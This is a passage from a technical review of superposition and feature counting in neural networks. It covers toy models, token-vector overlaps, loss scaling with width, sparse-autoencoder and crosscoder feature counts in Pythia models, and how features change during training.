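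The measure also has a weakness that could account for some of the noise. Adding the same vector c to every row of the output matrix adds c·h to every score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the predictions stay the same, but the overlaps change. The predictions stay exactly the same only if the model uses a separate matrix to represent its input tokens, which some models do not. A shared component that gave each pair a cosine of about 0.1 would raise the mean squared overlap to about 0.01, nearly eight times the floor for 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens. Liu and colleagues normalised the rows without first subtracting their average, so two models that make identical predictions could have different measured overlaps.

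### What toy models predict about width

In toy models the experimenter knows n, the number of features in the data, and can count how many the network represents at each width. Elhage and colleagues did this with 400 equally important and equally sparse features and 30 dimensions. When features far outnumbered dimensions, the number of features learned per dimension depended on how sparse the features were but hardly on the width, so doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. Over a wide range of sparsity, the model kept two features per dimension, arranged as pairs of opposite directions.

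Liu and colleagues gave the features unequal frequencies, as words have in natural language. The i-th most common feature occurred with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made rare features rarer. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Positive weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the model represents roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. Negative weight decay, which pushes each feature's vector towards length 1, produced strong superposition, in which the model represents all n features.

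Width affects the loss differently in the two regimes. In weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from dropped features and is proportional to their total frequency. For α above 1, this total falls with width m as m^−(α − 1), so with α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by 29%. In strong superposition, no features are dropped and the loss comes from interference. This loss depends on squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it.

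In toy models with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, the fitted exponents in the strong regime were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three frequency distributions. The exponent rose above 1 only when frequencies were very unequal. The rarest features then account for most of the loss. Common features get nearly perpendicular directions, but only about m²/2 vectors can have such small overlaps in m dimensions, so the remaining features overlap more.

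The number of features per dimension stays near 1 at every width in weak superposition, but in strong superposition it equals n/m and falls as the model widens, because the model already represents all n features.

Liu and colleagues set the regime themselves through weight decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, showed that width alone can move a toy model from representing some of the features to representing all of them. They trained models on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on an average input. To count the represented features they used the lengths sᵢ of the feature vectors:

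r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. In narrow models, the feature vectors split into two groups, one with lengths near zero and the other with lengths of order 1, although all the features were statistically identical. The second group, the represented features, grew with model width until it contained all 10,000. The represented fraction r/n rose continuously to 1 and then stayed there, which is why Guo and colleagues call the change a continuous phase transition.

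The transition occurs because a model can handle each feature in one of two ways, and only one of the costs depends on width. If the model drops a feature, it makes an error whenever that feature is active, however wide the model is. If it represents the feature, the cost is interference, which grows with the number of other active features and shrinks with width. Let Ē be the average number of active features. In a model that represents everything, the cost per feature is proportional to

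- Ē/n for dropping it
- (Ē²/(nm)) log(n/Ē) for representing it

Setting these equal gives a critical width m* that grows as Ē log(n/Ē). This expression is about 265 for the experiment above, but it omits a constant factor in m*. The critical width depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. Multiplying the number of features by 100 while keeping 50 active would less than double it.

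The loss depended only weakly on width below the transition and fell roughly as 1/m above it. The ratio r/m was above 1 at every width tested, so even the models that dropped features were in superposition. The ratio peaked around the transition, and since r cannot exceed n, widening the model past that point can only lower it.

Elhage and colleagues' result does not contradict this, since they considered only cases in which many more features remained to be learned. Together, the toy models predict that features per dimension could stay flat, rise or fall with width, depending on how many features the network has yet to represent. Unequal feature frequencies make the answer harder to predict, because Guo and colleagues found that the rarest features enter last, which raises the critical width. A language model could therefore represent every token but still lack many rare facts and concepts.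 This is loosely consistent with the Pythia probes, in which some properties had a dedicated neuron only in larger models.

Guo and colleagues tested their theory only on toy models with a single compressed layer, and mostly with independent features. They cite results from language models that are consistent with parts of it, including the fall in loss with width that Liu and colleagues measured. Another comes from Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width, which followed the same formula, the loss stopped improving at a level they attributed to dropped features.

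### From overlap to loss

Liu and colleagues went further than measuring overlaps and argued that interference explains much of why larger language models predict text better. Their argument starts from a simplified case in which h points exactly along the row of the correct token i. If all the overlaps are small, the main part of the prediction loss that depends on width is

½ e^(−‖Wᵢ‖) Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ / ‖Wᵢ‖)², summed over all j other than i

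If row lengths do not change with width, this expression falls at the same rate as the mean squared overlap, as 1/m.

To test the prediction they ran the models on four collections of text, using 10,000 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. They fitted the losses with

L = C/m^a + L₀

Here C and the exponent a were the same for all models, while L₀ was fitted separately for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L₀ covers the loss that greater width cannot remove, including loss from the uncertainty of language itself. The fit had 18 free parameters and gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Liu and colleagues derived a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results on the Chinchilla models, another family trained at many sizes.

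Both values are close to the predicted 1, though 0.91 differs from it by more than twice its stated uncertainty. They are also evidence against weak superposition if tokens are the relevant features. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, and weak superposition predicts that loss would then fall much more slowly.

But that inference depends on how frequent the features are, and nobody has measured this for features other than tokens. If the relevant features had α = 1.9, weak superposition would also give an exponent of about 0.9. Other theories predict a similar exponent without overlap between features. Liu and colleagues discuss one in which parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, so averaging over more parts reduces the loss as 1/m. They object that this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs, which probably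 doesn't describe language models.

Wider models in these families also have more layers, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that width and depth should contribute similar amounts to the loss, because developers choose them in roughly the most efficient proportion. If so, the combined loss could still fall approximately as 1/m. This remains a conjecture, because they had no independent estimate of how loss depends on depth. They also note that models beyond 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth, so the width argument applies less to them.

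Varying vocabulary size would test the interference account more directly than measuring the exponent does. The sum in the loss formula has n − 1 terms, each proportional to 1/m on average. Taken literally, this makes the width-dependent loss proportional to n/m, so a model with three times the vocabulary should have three times the coefficient C, unless longer rows offset the difference. The published fit uses a single C for four families with four different tokenizers. Training otherwise identical models with different vocabularies would show whether C scales this way, although a new tokenizer also changes what the model has to predict.

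In the toy models, changing the weight decay to increase superposition lowered the loss at the same width. The scaling result for language models does not include a comparable experiment. Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at unit length and trains faster, as a possible example of the same effect. But nGPT constrains the network's hidden states as well as its weights, so its speed could have other causes. Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism unproven and regard the match in exponents as a reason to test whether interference predicts the loss when width or feature statistics change.

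### Tokens and the features of inner layers

When tokens are treated as features, the number of features, n, is the vocabulary size, which the tokenizer's designers choose before any measurement. Vocabulary size barely changes within a model family, so tokens per dimension falls as width grows. We still have to measure whether the model represents all of the tokens, and row length is weaker evidence of this than in a toy model. In the toy model, a feature that is not worth representing ends up with a vector near zero. But a language model has to give unlikely tokens low scores, and a row that points away from the usual values of h does this well, so a long row could belong to a token that the model mostly suppresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training loss may favour nonzero rows for unimportant tokens.

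Tokens are also far from independent. After "I like", both "cats" and "dogs" are reasonable continuations, and a model can raise both scores at once if their vectors overlap. Liu and colleagues expect language to pull such vectors together. Some of the overlap then helps prediction, as in Prieto and colleagues' toy model of co-occurring words, but the mean squared overlap still counts it as interference.

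Inner layers may represent many features that don't correspond to any single token, such as the language of a passage or the topic of a document. The output matrix reads only the final state of the residual stream, so its rows cannot show how many of these features an earlier layer contains. The rows also don't describe the MLP's hidden layer. Shi and colleagues accept the measurements as evidence for one interpretation of the output matrix, but not as an explanation of how loss scales throughout the network.

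The geometric argument also applies to inner layers, but it gives little help in counting their features. Any large set of well-spread directions in the residual stream has a mean squared overlap near 1/m, where m is the width, whether the set contains 100,000 features or 100 million. At a width of 4,096, the minimum mean squared overlap differs by about 4% between those two counts, and a slight unevenness in the directions would hide the difference.

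## Dictionary-based counts by layer and model size

Counting the features in an inner layer requires a set of candidates, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs to compare all the layers of Pythia-70M. They found that the effective number of features was highest near the start of the network, which fits the evidence from neurons that Pythia's early layers are in heavy superposition. However, the paper gives two different values for the peak, and the SAE dictionaries may have produced part of the pattern.

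### The measurement on Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. In each layer, Bereska and colleagues measured the number of effective features, F, at three sites: the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, the vector that the MLP adds, and the residual stream after the layer. All three have 512 dimensions. The researchers used SAEs that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Each site has its own SAE with 32,768 latents.

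They took 20,000 texts from the Pile, the public collection used to train the Pythia models, and cut each to 512 characters. They then computed F for every site from the latents' activations over all tokens.

They had earlier tested the method on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons. F computed from SAEs correlated at r = 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' weights. This supports using F to rank networks, at least small ones, but does not show that the values of F are accurate.

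In Pythia-70M, the number of effective features, F, was highest in the MLP outputs, lower in the residual stream and by far the lowest in attention. Bereska and colleagues relate this order to the view that MLPs store knowledge while attention moves information. Across the layers, F rose to a peak at the MLP output of layer 1, fell through the middle layers, rose again and then fell at the end.

### Two values for the peak

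For the MLP output of layer 1, the graph's caption gives about 10,000 effective features, "20×" the number of neurons, but the text gives 5,600, out of 21,000 latents that were active at least once. The paper does not explain the difference. F depends on the sample, so the two values could come from samples of different sizes. Bereska and colleagues report that F levels off after 20,000 texts, but their full sample was 20,000 texts, so they could not confirm this with a larger one.

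The word "neurons" in the caption causes another problem. The MLP in each layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons in its hidden layer, but its output has only 512 dimensions. Features per dimension, ψ, is four times as high with the smaller number:

| Count for the MLP output of layer 1 | Value | Divided by 512 | Divided by 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective features, according to the text | 5,600 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
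| Effective features, according to the caption | about 10,000 | 19.5 | 4.9 |
| Latents active at least once | 21,000 | 41.0 | 10.3 |

The correct width here is 512, the width of the MLP's output. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists the layer-1 dictionary under "MLP Post", which suggests the hidden layer, but gives the MLP's output as the source of the dictionary's activations. The caption's factor of 20 is also possible only with a width of 512. With the hidden layer's 2,048 neurons, it would require about 41,000 effective features, more than the dictionary's 32,768 latents.

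The ratio is therefore between 11 and 20 features per output dimension. Counting features per MLP neuron would require a dictionary trained on the hidden layer. The choice of width also affects the comparison between sites. If the MLP's 5,600 effective features were divided by 2,048, a residual stream with only 1,400 would have the same ratio.

All the values in the table are above 1, so at both widths more latents fire than there are dimensions. This supports superposition, as long as feature splitting does not account for most of the latents. The exact ratio is less informative, because a dictionary with 64 latents per dimension cannot give a ψ above 64, however many features the layer has.

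### What the dictionaries contribute

Marks and colleagues used the same dictionary size and sparsity weight (λ = 0.1) at every site, but the resulting dictionaries differ greatly. The table below gives the share of latents that were live (fired at least once in a test sample) and the average number active per token (L0).

| Layer | MLP live | MLP L0 | Residual live | Residual L0 | Attention live | Attention L0 |
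|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5 | 41% | 59 | 17% | 128 |
| 1 | 44% | 69 | 38% | 54 | 17% | 127 |
| 2 | 31% | 88 | 27% | 108 | 12% | 215 |
| 3 | 25% | 160 | 22% | 68 | 13% | 169 |
| 4 | 29% | 100 | 27% | 61 | 14% | 132 |
| 5 | 35% | 102 | 45% | 72 | 20% | 144 |

(The paper describes the test sample for live latents as 512 tokens, but it must have been larger. With five latents active per token, 512 tokens could activate at most about 2,600 latents in the MLP of layer 0, and 40% of the dictionary is 13,107.)

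The share of live MLP latents has much the same profile as F. It peaks in layer 1, falls to a minimum in layer 3 and rises again but, unlike F, does not fall at the end. The similarity is expected because F cannot exceed the number of latents that fire. So many latents may be dead in the middle layers because the network has fewer features there, or because the SAEs trained less well. Dead latents are a common failure in SAE training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found up to 90% dead latents when they took no measures against them, and only 7% in their largest dictionary when they did.

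The L0 values give some reason to think that a site's low F could reflect how the SAE divides up the activations rather than how many features the network represents. Among the MLP outputs, layer 3 has the fewest live latents but the most active on each token. Attention, the site with the lowest F, has about half as many live latents as the other sites and usually two or three times as many active at once. An SAE with few live latents may have to combine more of them to reconstruct an activation. Retraining the SAEs with few dead latents and a fixed L0 would show whether the dip in the middle layers remains.

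The live shares also give little reason to rank MLP outputs above the residual stream. Averaged over layers, the share is 34% for MLP outputs and 33% for the residual stream, and in layers 0 and 5 the residual stream has more live latents than the MLP output. The gap between attention and the other two sites is much clearer.

### Reconstruction error by depth

Gao and colleagues compared how well TopK autoencoders could reconstruct each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. With the same dictionary size and number of active latents, a layer with more features should be harder to reconstruct, other things being equal.

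In the residual stream, the error was lowest in the early layers, rose with depth, then dropped at the end of the network. For the vectors that attention and the MLPs add to the stream, the error peaked around the middle. Neither pattern matches the early peak of F in Pythia-70M.

The measures are not equivalent, and the models differ too. Error can also rise because more features are active at once or because part of the activation has no sparse structure at all. A lower error also does not always mean the SAE has captured more of what the network uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction, predictions got steadily worse the deeper the layer, even at the last layers, where the error fell.

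They also found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that the residual stream represents more features at those positions. If so, any feature count depends on the length of the texts. The Pythia-70M measurement used texts of at most 512 characters, or somewhat over 100 tokens of ordinary English, so it would miss features that depend on a longer context. If these features occur mainly in later layers, as seems likely, short texts would make the early layers look relatively rich in features.

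### Comparison with intrinsic dimension

Bereska and colleagues note that their profile resembles curves of intrinsic dimension, which often rise to a peak and then fall. They cite Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who studied image networks. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions that can describe the data with minimal loss of information. For instance, a curved sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although its points have three coordinates.

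A common estimator, TWO-NN, uses only the distances from each activation vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points are evenly spread near each vector, the number of points within a radius r grows as r^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. It follows that

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the nearest one in 83% of cases, compared with only 15% in 20 dimensions. The estimator finds the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

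Several studies have found a peak, but not always at the same depth. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) found it in roughly the first third of protein and image transformers, while *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found it in the intermediate layers of language models. In the second study's controls, the peak was much smaller on random text and absent in untrained models, so it depends on both training and the structure of language. Bereska and colleagues do not report such controls for their Pythia-70M profile.

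The resemblance is weak confirmation, mainly because F and intrinsic dimension measure different things. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features with perpendicular directions, and exactly one is active at a time, with varying strength. Every activation vector then lies on one of 1,000 lines. With enough data, its nearest neighbours lie on the same line, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but F is 1,000 if the features are equally active overall. If k features are active at a time, the intrinsic dimension is k, however many features the layer has.

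Intrinsic dimension is therefore closer in meaning to L0 than to F, and in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues L0 and F vary differently across layers. The L0 of the MLP outputs peaks in layer 3, where the share of live latents is lowest. If L0 is a fair guide, the intrinsic dimension of these outputs should also be highest in layer 3, where F is near its lowest.

Peak intrinsic dimensions are also much smaller than F, which is in the thousands for Pythia-70M. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 for six models with residual streams of 768 to 2,048 dimensions, or 1–3% of the width. The peak hardly changed with width in those six models, but it grew from 25 to 32 with model size in the three image transformers of the 2023 study.

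Intrinsic dimension also depends on the inputs. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) measured it at the last token of prompts containing different numbers of worked examples. The profiles were similar in the early layers but diverged from the middle of the network onwards. One could therefore probably match intrinsic dimension to many different profiles of F by choosing suitable prompts. Moreover, predicting a broad peak in the first half of a six-layer network is a weak test, and a single-peaked curve does not account for the later rise in Pythia-70M's profile.

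### The same direction in several dictionaries

Adding up residual stream counts from all layers does not give the number of features in the whole network, because each layer adds to the stream and does not replace it. If layer 0 writes 1,000 features to the stream and later layers leave them unchanged, separate dictionaries for six layers will each contain the same 1,000, and the sum will be 6,000. A direction that an MLP writes can likewise appear in both the MLP's dictionary and those of the residual stream.

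In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers to study how much the layers have in common. They treated each layer's activation vector as a separate training example, so one latent could fire at any layer. The main experiments used TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and an expansion factor of 64.

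For each latent, they calculated how its total activation was distributed over the layers and took the variance of the layer number under this distribution. They then divided the average of these variances by the variance for all latents together. The ratio is 0 if every latent is active in only one layer and 1 if every latent is distributed over the layers like the dictionary as a whole. In a six-layer model with activation spread evenly over the layers, the overall variance is 35/12, or about 2.9. A latent equally active in two adjacent layers has a variance of 0.25, or 9% of the overall variance, and one equally active in four adjacent layers has 43%.

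Over 10 million tokens, the measured ratios were between 54% and 88% in eight models and tended to be higher in larger models. The typical latent is therefore active across much of the network. The ratio also rose with the expansion factor. If the SAE shared latents between layers only because it had too few of them, a larger dictionary should have reduced the sharing.

On any single token, however, a latent was usually active at only one layer, and that layer changed from token to token. Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to switch on at one layer and stay on in later layers. The variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of the variance for the same latent over all tokens. Features in the residual stream thus do not persist as simply as in the example with 1,000 features, at least as the SAE represents them. The counts for different layers still overlap, because if a latent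 fires at layer 2 on some tokens and at layer 5 on others, separate dictionaries for those layers would both have to include it.

The SAEs for Pythia-70M give a rough idea of the double counting. The multi-layer SAE has 32,768 latents and leaves 9.7% of the variance unexplained on average. The six residual-stream dictionaries of Marks and colleagues have 196,608 latents in total and leave between 4% and 15% unexplained, with two to three times as many active per token. Only about 65,500 of those latents were live in the test sample, so it is fairer to say that the multi-layer SAE leaves a similar share unexplained with half as many latents. Part of the difference could also come from the two groups' different training methods.

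Lawson and colleagues also considered that the same feature might have different directions at different layers. They applied the tuned lens, a set of linear maps from earlier work that translates each layer's activations into the form used by the last layer. They expected more sharing between layers, but the ratio over all tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, and the single-token variance rose as a share of each latent's total.

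### Crosscoders

A crosscoder handles changing directions within the dictionary itself. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse crosscoders for cross-layer features and model diffing* (2024). It reads the activations of all layers together, computes one set of latents from them, and uses those latents to reconstruct every layer. With aₗ for the activation vector at layer l, the equations are

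z = ReLU(Σ Eₗaₗ + b), summed over layers

aₗ′ = Dₗz + cₗ, for each layer

Each latent i has one activation zᵢ per token but a separate direction dᵢₗ for every layer, which is column i of the matrix Dₗ. The training loss is

loss = Σ ‖aₗ − aₗ′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ (Σ ‖dᵢₗ‖)

The first sum runs over layers. In the penalty, the outer sum runs over latents and the inner sum over layers. If a feature first appears in layer 2 and persists, one latent can represent it, so the feature counts once. The latent's directions have length zero in layers 0 and 1 and nonzero length from layer 2 on, which shows where the feature is present.

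One latent that contributes to four layers incurs the same penalty as four latents that contribute the same amounts to one layer each, so the penalty alone does not favour sharing a latent across layers. But sharing leaves three latents free to represent something else, which matters when the dictionary size is limited.

A crosscoder can also detect features that separate dictionaries for each layer miss. Some researchers suspect that a network can represent one concept through weak activity in several layers together, which Lawson and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their layer-by-layer analysis could overlook such features. Adding up the counts from each layer therefore counts repeated features more than once and misses features that are visible only across layers.

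The right divisor for converting a crosscoder's count into features per dimension is unclear. The six residual-stream vectors of Pythia-70M have 3,072 coordinates in total, but they are successive states of one 512-dimensional stream. Dividing F by 512 gives a value six times as high as dividing it by 3,072.

Lawson and colleagues tried and abandoned a similar design, in which they joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. This design uses a single set of latent activations to describe a token at every layer, so it cannot show how the token's representation changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that a joint description makes sense when early layers mainly represent the token itself and later layers mainly represent its context. A crosscoder is therefore better suited to counting the features of a whole network than to comparing its layers.

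### Larger models

Bereska and colleagues measured F in only one language model, so their profile cannot show how F changes with model size. Gao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from GPT-4 and a series of other models of increasing size that share its architecture and training setup. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream five sixths of the way through each model, with 32 latents active per token. They scaled every activation vector to length 1, so differences in activation size between models cannot explain the results.

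Larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues describe the error for a dictionary of n latents as the sum of a part that falls as n^(−β) and a part that no dictionary removes. They give β as about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, and their fit for GPT-4 with 32 active latents implies a β of about 0.16. Halving the removable part of the error would therefore take about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and about 70 times as many for GPT-4.

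The natural explanation is that larger models represent more features, many of them rare, but there are others. A larger model may have more features active on each token, so a limit of 32 leaves more of them out. Its activations may also contain more material that cannot be broken down into sparse features. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case with random Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. These vectors have no features to find, yet dictionaries still reduced the error, though slowly, with a β of 0.04. Slow improvement can therefore mean less structure rather than more features.

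The part of the error that remains is large, about 20% of the variance in the fit for GPT-4 with 32 active latents. By the same fit, a dictionary of 16 million latents would leave about 30% unexplained in total. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A count of latents for a model of this size leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, including information the model uses.

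For the same reason, the largest published dictionaries cannot show which model has more features. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 has about 15 million live latents, and Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 12 million. But Anthropic's dictionary started with twice as many latents and lost far more of them during training.

Features per dimension could stay constant even if the number of features grows. Lawson and colleagues trained multi-layer SAEs with a fixed expansion factor of 64, so the number of latents grew in proportion to the residual stream's width. The SAEs left 9.7% of the variance unexplained for Pythia-70M, 10.6% for Pythia-1.4B, which is four times as wide, and 8.1% to 10.6% for the three intermediate sizes. Dictionaries with the same number of latents per dimension therefore worked about equally well across this family, as one would expect if features per dimension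 hardly changed. But this is weak evidence, because the larger models mostly have more layers for one dictionary to cover, and because a good reconstruction does not require one latent per feature.

The reconstruction error was higher in two larger models from other families, at 21.0% for Gemma 2 2B and 29.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. Size is probably not the only cause, since the error did not rise with model size within the Pythia family. Replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed Gemma's predictions about four times as much as Llama's, even though Gemma's error was lower.

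In one experiment, Bereska and colleagues changed the width of a network while keeping its task the same. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, to build a network that reverses a sequence. Its residual stream had 45 dimensions, but F was only about 12. When they compressed the stream into fewer dimensions, F stayed near 12 and ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1. The smaller width alone more than tripled ψ, with no change in the number of features. Below 12 dimensions, F fell along with the width, and the network eventually stopped working. The researchers think the network could not use superposition because its features are active on nearly every input.

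These studies report nothing comparable for language models, and Bereska and colleagues leave tests on models with billions of parameters to future work. Open collections of SAEs would greatly reduce the work such tests require. Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues released in 2024, contains SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models across layers and sites. A researcher could compute F from it directly, but would have to choose dictionaries with similar L0 and reconstruction error across layers to avoid the problem seen in Pythia-70M.

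## Changes during training

Most measurements so far come from networks that had finished training. The number of effective features, F, can also change during training, and training conditions can change it even when the architecture stays the same. This matters when comparing widths, because wide and narrow models seldom differ only in width.

### Grokking

Some networks show grokking, in which they first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Bereska and colleagues studied this in a small network that computes (a + b) mod 53, the remainder when a + b is divided by 53. The network trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. It gave each number a 12-dimensional vector and combined the two vectors in a hidden layer of 48 neurons. The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 250 steps for 25,000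 steps.

F fell sharply when the network began to generalise, at epoch 60 according to the paper. Since the width was fixed, features per dimension, ψ, fell by the same factor. The suggested explanation is that the network first stores individual pairs using many overlapping features, then replaces this lookup table with a compact representation of the rule.

"Epoch 60" probably means the 60th of the 100 checkpoints, at step 15,000. An epoch is normally one pass through the training data, which takes only nine steps here with batches of 128. Sixty such passes would end at step 540, too early for checkpoints 250 steps apart to show a sharp change.

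The researchers also compared F with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, describe as a measure of the geometry of the loss landscape. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained solution whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε. For small ε, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

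V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss near the solution is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight has no effect, and these settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A lower LLC means that the weights can vary more without raising the loss, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

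F and the LLC had a correlation of 0.908 over the run, although the LLC rose at first and then declined smoothly, while F dropped abruptly. The correlation is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because any two quantities that decline during training will be correlated. Neighbouring checkpoints are also far from independent, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 is too low. The paper reports only one random seed. Training several seeds that generalise at different times could show whether the timing of the drop in F shifts with the transition.

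### Features across pretraining checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed individual features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used crosscoders to combine activations from one middle layer at 32 checkpoints, rather than from several layers at one checkpoint. The length of a latent's vector at each checkpoint showed how strongly the feature was present.

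Some latents were present in the untrained network. They weakened suddenly at about step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then usually persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that depend on wider context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 latents, a language model's ratings of their complexity correlated only moderately (r = 0.31) with how late they peaked.

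Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Their loss approached the lowest value a model can reach using only these frequencies. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar order using a series of SAEs. They initialized each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE so that a latent could keep its identity over time. Their main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M, with further tests on other Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Latents for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start, while those for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later.

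To measure how suddenly features form, they took the 25 tokens that most activated each latent at the end of training. At every checkpoint, they measured how similar these tokens' activation vectors were to each other and compared the result with the same measure for randomly chosen tokens. For most concepts, the difference grew gradually. Ge and colleagues found that some features form gradually and others abruptly, so the turning point at step 1,000 does not mean that all features appear at once.

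Feature directions also change during training. In Pythia-160M, a latent's directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, and Xu and colleagues found that directions continued to drift after the features' meanings had settled. An SAE fitted to the final model would therefore miss features that an earlier checkpoint represents in other directions. Comparing counts over time requires either a crosscoder or a new dictionary for each checkpoint, trained with the same settings.

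### Total dimensionality is not a feature count

Ge and colleagues also tried to measure superposition directly at each checkpoint, with a quantity that Elhage and colleagues had introduced for toy models. If wᵢ is the direction of latent i and ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the latent's dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², summed over all j including i

A latent that is perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Two latents of equal length that point in opposite directions, and are perpendicular to all others, have a dimensionality of 1/2 each. Ge and colleagues summed the dimensionalities of all latents and divided the total by the width of the residual stream.

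The ratio fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 0.7 in Pythia-160M. It followed the same course in Pythia-6.9B but stayed lower, which the paper attributes to a dictionary with 8 latents per dimension, compared with 128 for Pythia-160M. The paper interprets the fall and rise as a sign that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

Total dimensionality does not measure how many features share a dimension. Two perpendicular vectors in a plane have a dimensionality of 1 each, so the total is 2. Four vectors arranged as two perpendicular pairs of opposites have a dimensionality of 1/2 each, so the total is also 2. The ratio of total dimensionality to the number of dimensions is therefore 1 in both cases, although only the second arrangement has more vectors than dimensions. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and it reaches that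 limit whenever vectors of equal length are spread evenly, however many there are.

A low ratio means the directions crowd into part of the space. In this respect the measure is closer to the mean squared overlap of token vectors than to ψ. The rise after the turning point indicates that the latents' directions spread over more of the residual stream, which could happen whether or not the number of features increased.

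Counting the latents present at each checkpoint would come closer to measuring features per dimension, but the crosscoder uses a single dictionary for all 32 checkpoints. Twenty of these come before step 10,000, in the first 7% of training. A different selection could shift latents towards features from other periods and change the curve.

### Changes late in training

A model's features can keep changing after its test scores level off. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM) with about one billion parameters each. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement had mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

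They also estimated how much each latent contributed to the grammatical task at different checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, one latent that responds to "man", often as a singular noun, had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion.

Wang and colleagues found a similar recurring pattern in the gradients of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At 19 training checkpoints, they measured how strongly the gradient of the loss was concentrated in the directions that encode each of 12 linguistic concepts. For some concepts, this concentration peaked more than once, even though probes usually became steadily better at detecting the concepts. Neither result measures superposition, but both make it risky to assume that two models with equal test scores have reached the same stage in developing their representations.

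### Learning speed with a fixed bottleneck

In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how superposition affects the speed of learning. They trained toy networks to multiply each of 1,024 features by its own target number. Feature i occurs with probability proportional to i^(−a), and its target is i^(−b).

Without superposition, each feature has its own weight, which approaches the target at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. After t steps, the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features. The loss comes mostly from the rest:

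loss ∝ Σ i^(−(a + 2b)), summed over i above t^(1/a)

This sum falls as t^(−α), where α = (a + 2b − 1)/a. With a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps.

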